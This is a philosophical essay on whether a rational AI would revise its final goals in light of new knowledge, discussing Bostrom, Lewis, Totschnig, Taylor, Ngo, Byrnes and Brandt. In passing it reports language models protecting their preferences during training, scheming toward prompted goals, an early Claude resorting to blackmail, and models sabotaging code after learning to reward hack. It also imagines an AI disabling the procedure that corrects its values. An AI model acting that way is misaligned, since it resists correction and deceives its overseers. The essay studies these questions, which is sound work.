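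Bostrom's argument about protecting goals is a prediction, and the same reasoning kept the valley AI from switching to bees. He allows some exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might also delete part of its goals if that part is unlikely ever to matter enough to justify the storage it uses. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a hypothetical case in which a more powerful AI kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the maximiser should obey.

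In these cases the agent changes its goal because the change serves the goal it already has. Another of Bostrom's exceptions better supports the third premise. An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. If an AI wanted above all to have the goals it would endorse on reflection, new knowledge could lead it to revise its other goals. But someone would have to give it that goal, or training would have to produce it.

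Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when goal protection fails. They conclude that the ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. Suppose the valley contains a million pebbles and the AI considers wanting pebbles instead of trees. The switch is worth a million by the goal it would then have, but almost nothing by its present goal. An agent that judged by the new goal would readily abandon any difficult goal for an easy one, but not because it had learned anything about the worth of either.

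Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, objects that the argument assumes a perfect reasoner. Any usable model of the world is simpler than the world, so an agent that would never knowingly change its goal might still do so by mistake. Designers may also prefer agents that settle for a good enough action or avoid risks, and Dennis thinks such agents might sometimes change their utility functions deliberately. This weakens the prediction that goals will stay fixed, but an agent that changes its goal by mistake is not responding to the facts. There is also experimental evidence of goal protection, since at least one language model has used information about its training to try to preserve its preferences.

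### If wanting were believing

The valley AI keeps its probabilities and utilities separate. If wanting something were simply believing it to be good, evidence about what is good would change desires directly, and the third premise would hold for any rational agent. In papers from 1988 and 1996, the philosopher David Lewis tried to show that decision theory rules out this view of desire. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) calls the view the desire-as-belief thesis, which says that a rational agent desires something to the extent that she believes it to be good.

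A small example gives the core of the problem. Ann thinks it 50 per cent likely that she will visit her aunt on Sunday and 60 per cent likely that visiting would be good, and she treats the two questions as unrelated. That leaves four possibilities:

| | Visiting would be good | Visiting would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| Ann visits | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ann does not visit | 0.3 | 0.2 |

According to the thesis, the strength of her desire to visit is 0.6. Now she learns that the bottom right possibility is false. The other three add up to 0.8, so the probability that visiting would be good rises to 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, and her desire should rise with it. But in the decision theory Lewis used, the value of visiting is an average over the ways a visit could turn out. Her new information doesn't change the top row, where the chance of a good visit is still three in five. If a good visit is worth 1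 and any other visit 0, visiting is still worth 0.6, so her desire would have to be both 0.75 and 0.6, which is impossible.

Philosophers dispute how much this proves. Hájek and Pettit suggest that "good" may work a little like "here", in that its meaning depends partly on the speaker's state of mind. Ann's belief that visiting is good would then have a different content after the news, and the two numbers would not conflict. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that Lewis assumed that learning something is true never changes how desirable it is. This assumption conflicts with the standard form of his own decision theory. Even without it, they refute some versions of the thesis. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, calls the proof unsound, though he reports that most critics accept it and try to limit its implications.

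*Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome 1991) offers a replacement that both sides can accept: a rational person desires a thing in proportion to its expected goodness. Ann should expect a visit to have a goodness of 0.6 both before and after the news, so the conflict disappears. On this view, evidence can change desires, since learning that the aunt is ill might raise the goodness Ann expects from a visit. However, evidence about goodness changes desires in this way only if they already follow goodness, and the valley AI's desires follow the number of trees. Convincing it that trees have no value would not lower its utility for a tree, and Broome's thesis would at most imply that the AI was irrational.

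### What counts as a tree

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, gives the fullest case for the third premise. He calls the argument for goal protection the finality argument and finds the usual replies to it inconclusive. One reply is that people change what they live for, but the argument's defenders say that human minds are a jumble and never had a truly final goal. Another is that refusing ever to reconsider a goal seems stupid, but the defenders call this a human prejudice. Totschnig himself objects that the defenders treat an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world. He thinks the goal depends on that understanding for both its meaning and its validity.

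He illustrates the problem of meaning with a puzzle from the philosopher Steve Petersen about Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. If the AI has used up all the paper and all the people, are the objects it makes still paperclips? A technical definition would only postpone such questions. Physicists define the metre by the distance light travels in a vacuum in a fraction of a second, and these terms depend on theories that could prove wrong. Someone who received an old order today to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would have to either give up or guess what the person who wrote it would have wanted with better information. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark similarly worries that a machine told to make human life as meaningful as possible might discover that the goal is undefined.

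The AI in the valley would meet this problem in a stand of aspens, where thousands of genetically identical trunks can grow from a single root system. The AI has to decide whether the stand is thousands of trees or one, and no further fact about aspens will settle the question. The answer affects how much of its budget should go to the stand. Bostrom's reason for protecting goals can't help, because the AI can't compare the two readings by counting trees until it has decided what counts as a tree. So knowledge can force even a perfectly rational agent to add something to its final goal. The change is modest, though, because both readings are about trees and neither would give the AI a goal about bees.

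Totschnig expects much more from the argument about validity. An AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are, and would know that a goal has authority only if some higher value supports it. Philosophers have traced values to the objective world, to reason, to evolution and to the individual will. Totschnig thinks that on each of these views a general AI would eventually replace the goal its makers gave it. He concludes that both the fear of a paperclip maximiser and the hope of a superhuman AI that stays under human control are unfounded.

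The weak step in the argument is from knowing that a goal lacks a justification to giving it up. The valley AI already knows that it wants trees because of a typing error. Totschnig calls a goal without a justification "irrelevant and moot". That is true for an agent that wants its goals to be justified, as many people do, but the dispute is about whether an AI would want this.

Pär Segerdahl makes a related criticism on The Ethics Blog (2022). Totschnig accuses other philosophers of modeling future AI on today's narrow machines. Segerdahl thinks Totschnig in turn models it on a human being who examines her own life and revises its aims. This criticism gives a reason to doubt that a general intelligence must resemble people in this respect, though it does not show that AI will keep its goals.

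Some writers think recent experiments support Totschnig. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) cites an experiment by Meinke and colleagues as evidence that an AI could change its own goals. But the models in that experiment mostly schemed in pursuit of goals their prompts had given them, which looks more like protecting a goal than revising one.

Dennis questions what counts as revision. An AI with the permanent final goal of serving humanity might make paperclips for a while and stop once there were enough. It would never change its final goal, but it would drop so many lesser ones that most people would call it autonomous. Such an agent may be enough in practice for someone who hopes the third premise is true, provided its final goal is a good one.

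### Values that arrive with knowledge

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligence can't work without values. He starts from the premise that no agent can search every option, which also favours caching. Chess alone allows roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, so an intelligent agent needs a sense of which few options are relevant. Heylighen regards this sense as a set of values. Animals acquired theirs through evolution, and language models learn theirs from human writing, which conveys values along with facts.

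On this view, a model completes the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with words like "wrong" because that is how people write. A model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory would not suggest feeding people into it, even if it had information on how to turn flesh into wire, because nothing in its training text would make that a plausible next step. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

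The chess example partly counts against this conclusion. The best chess programs rely on learned judgements of this kind, but they beat every human player with winning as their only goal. An agent may need thousands of intermediate values to choose its actions, and all of them can serve one final goal.

Heylighen's account of language models is more convincing as a description of how they start out than of how they behave after later training, which can change them a good deal. The early version of Claude that resorted to blackmail and the models that began to sabotage code after learning to reward hack had also learned from human writing, and there is no sign that they had forgotten what they knew about ethics. Heylighen accepts that developers must train models to refuse harmful requests. He also describes the models' goals as coming from their users, so a model of this kind would have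 no final goal of its own to revise. Even if a model acquired its values together with its knowledge, learning one more fact need not change them.

### Neither independent nor convergent

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor takes a position between Bostrom's and Totschnig's. Taylor mainly criticises a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, due to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which holds that giving an intelligent agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it. Taylor also rejects the opposite extreme, that all minds converge on the same goals as they become more intelligent, and proposes an "obliqueness thesis" instead. On this view, an agent's beliefs and values cannot be neatly separated, so greater intelligence tends to change values as well as improve beliefs, but it does not make all agents' values agree.

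One argument holds that greater intelligence would change what an agent wants. No agent can do the full expected-utility calculation in a complicated world, so any claim about intelligence and goals has to cover agents that only approximate it. Such agents often have inconsistent preferences. Someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and a trader could then charge them a penny for each swap indefinitely. An agent clever enough to notice this would have a reason to change at least one of these preferences, though no fact about drinks determines which.

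The strength of this argument depends on how often such traders appear. Bostrom makes a similar point about inconsistent beliefs: an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit them may reasonably decide that fixing them isn't worth the effort. The argument also gives an agent that is already consistent, such as the AI in the valley, no reason to change. It applies better to systems that start with inconsistent trained preferences, as language models probably do.

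Taylor also argues that behaviour can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values. Suppose one person thinks rain has a probability of 0.2, and values carrying an umbrella at 10 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry. Carrying it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2. Another person thinks rain has a probability of 0.5, and values carrying the umbrella at 4 in the rain and −1.6 in the dry. Carrying it is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1.6, which is also 1.2. If their values differ by the same proportions in every other choice, they will always act alike, even after hearing the same forecast. Since intelligence clearly constrains beliefs, and part of a belief can be redescribed as a value, Taylor doubts that values are wholly independent of intelligence. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one from limited computation. It concerns how an observer describes an agent, and a machine could still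 store its probabilities and utilities separately.

A third argument uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It runs a simulated market in which programs bet on each statement, and the market prices, which serve as the probabilities, improve as proofs come in. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, so two such systems can permanently disagree about their probabilities. Those disagreements resemble differences in values. But a system can't identify these statements in advance, and its estimates for them keep changing to fit everything else it believes. If good reasoning under limited resources generally works like this, an agent would have no part that reflection leaves unchanged. However, the method is far too slow to run on real problems, so it is an idealisation, as expected utility is.

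Taylor adds that proposals to build an agent from separate belief and value parts tend to fail when examined, because a powerful enough search inside the belief part could produce a process with aims of its own. Most of these failures are thought experiments. They suggest that a clean separation would be hard to engineer, but they don't show that a more intelligent agent would revise its final goals.

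The argument about ontology, an agent's account of what kinds of things exist, bears most directly on the third premise. People describe what they value in terms of friends, homes and fairness, but physics describes a world of fields and particles. An agent that adopts a better ontology has to restate its values in it. Ideally, everything in the old description would correspond to something in the new one, and the relations between things would stay the same. Historical changes of theory did not fit this ideal, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for carrying values across. The aspens are a small example of the problem, and an agent that rebuilt its whole picture of the world might face thousands at once. Bostrom also recognises the problem, in a note on agents that translate their goals into a new ontology. He treats the translation as preserving the goal, but Taylor doubts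 that a faithful translation always exists.

Two further arguments are based on humans. People who have thought hard about ethics accept some counterintuitive conclusions more often than others do, for example that a person's identity can't depend on having the same atoms, because identical arrangements of atoms are indistinguishable. Taylor takes this as a sign that thinking leads minds to notice symmetries and adjust their values to respect them. But people who like tidy principles may be more inclined to study ethics in the first place. Taylor also observes that human brains have no identifiable part that holds values and stays unaffected by language and reflection. This is probably right, but it is weak evidence about a machine designed to have such a part.

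Yudkowsky answers doubts that intelligence and final goals are independent with a thought experiment. If aliens credibly offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people could easily work out how to make a great many, and a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning. Taylor accepts most of this, but notes that the people would also keep revising their views about which aliens to trust and what those aliens would accept as a paperclip. When pressed on how far values follow intelligence, Taylor guesses almost completely, but admits that it is unclear what such a guess would measure.

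### Simpler values

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a process that could produce such changes in an AI, in which it learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they recast Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. In ethics, a person with ordinary moral intuitions, who values honesty for its own sake, may come to care only about total welfare. Honesty would then change from a final goal to an instrumental one, and the person may start lying whenever it increases welfare.

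Ngo thinks two pressures govern the process. One is simplicity, which neural network training favours because simple solutions generalise better. The other is conservatism, the pressure to keep existing values, which training also supplies to some extent because each step changes the network only slightly. An AI that valued emotional connection with its users and seeming trustworthy might systematise these into gaining influence over people. One that valued obedience and human morality might arrive at doing what people would want in an idealised setting. Values can also narrow, so an AI that valued resources in general might end up valuing money if it then trained only where money was the sole resource. Ngo expects AIs to be more conservative than people, since a larger network has less need for simple solutions.

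A commenter on the post asks why an agent that values three things, and finds a single principle behind them, would adopt the principle in their place. The agent still values the three things, and should use the principle only as a shortcut. Ngo replies that an agent that kept its old values would often be unable to tell what to do. A person with rules against lying and against hurting people has no procedure for cases in which the rules conflict, and may not be sure what counts as a lie.

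This reply works where there is a gap, as with the aspens. But the person who gave up honesty overturned cases that the old value had already settled, and an agent that judged such a change by its existing values would refuse it. The agent would accept the change only if it cared about simplicity for its own sake. Otherwise, training would have to change the agent's values without its agreement, and the agent would not be revising them because of anything it had learned. Ngo calls the idea speculative and gives no example of an existing AI whose values have changed in this way.

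### Means that become ends

The arguments so far assume that an agent's final goals are distinct from its instrumental ones. Byrnes doubts that the brain distinguishes the two. When he first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket because he wanted to look at Twitter. After enough repetitions, his brain had given the action some of the credit for what followed, and he found himself reaching for the phone with no idea why. He also mentions a survey in which some people counted the existence of beautiful things as a final goal, even if they were buried where nobody would ever see them. He suspects many people would say they had never thought about it.

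A cached value whose reason has gone becomes a final goal when the agent starts planning to satisfy it. A habit produces an action when the right cue appears, but a final goal also shapes plans. A miser who began saving for his old age may go hungry in old age to protect his savings, and by then he wants the money for itself. Whether the value persists without its reason is a less reliable guide. Suppose Byrnes closed his Twitter account. If the urge to reach for the phone then disappeared, it was instrumental. If it remained, it would serve no further purpose, but the same would be true of the rat's lever pressing, and it is odd to say that the rat values pressing for itself.

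*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an earlier post by Byrnes, describes how this could happen in a machine. The imagined agent has a planner that acts on learned desires. A separate, very simple procedure edits those desires whenever a reward differs from what the planner expected. The procedure does not understand the world, so it might raise or lower the value of whatever the planner is thinking about at the time. Desires formed this way will be partly inconsistent, and some will attach to things that merely accompanied the reward.

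A planner that knows enough about itself will eventually learn about this procedure, and may want to stop it. Byrnes would not mind if his taste in ice cream moved from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children. An AI that cared that way about a cached value could avoid the experiences that would correct it, or disable the procedure. The simple model-free agent at the lever eventually gave up the bad food because it had no way to resist the change. So greater knowledge and better planning could make a motive harder to remove.

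Designers might avoid the problem by recording where each learned value came from. Byrnes imagines a link from "reach for the phone" back to "Twitter", and from there to some innate drive. He thinks the links would probably not affect what the AI did, but would help people interpret it. An agent could use such a record to find every value whose original reason no longer held, but it would drop those values only if it already regarded them as means. An agent that had come to want the thing itself would treat the record as just another fact about where its values came from, like the engineer's typing error.

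### Knowing and bringing to mind

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt uses facts alone to judge whether a desire is rational. A desire is rational, whatever its object, if it would survive what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments. A man who hoards food because he went hungry as a child may know that the shops will open tomorrow and still want to hoard. On Brandt's account, his desire is irrational if it would fade when he pictured the full shelves every time he felt the urge.

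Brandt asks for repetition because he thinks people gain and lose many desires through association. Each vivid thought works somewhat like another trial, much as an agent can lower a cached value by rehearsing imagined presses. This fits the human evidence, in which knowledge changed stored values only with time and effort. On this reading, the man's hoarding is a cached value, and the therapy can update it without his living through years of full shops.

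A unified reasoner would get nothing from the repetition, because it would learn nothing new by picturing a fact again. Any desire that remained after it first learned the facts would also survive the therapy. The valley AI's desire for trees would pass Brandt's test, and so would Parfit's man's indifference to Tuesdays, if all his desires were as responsive to facts. The test can remove desires that depend on errors or on failing to keep facts in mind, but it can't determine which final goals an agent with neither problem should have.

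Existing language models are not in that position, so the test could still tell us something about them. Researchers could tell a model once, in its prompt, why a trained preference no longer makes sense, and measure how often it still acts on the preference. They could then train a copy on its own written reflections about the same facts, in many forms and settings, and measure again. A preference that persisted after the prompt but not after the training would resemble the hoarder's. One that persisted after both could be a final goal or a habit too strong for the training to remove. To tell which, the researchers would need to check whether the model made plans to satisfy it.
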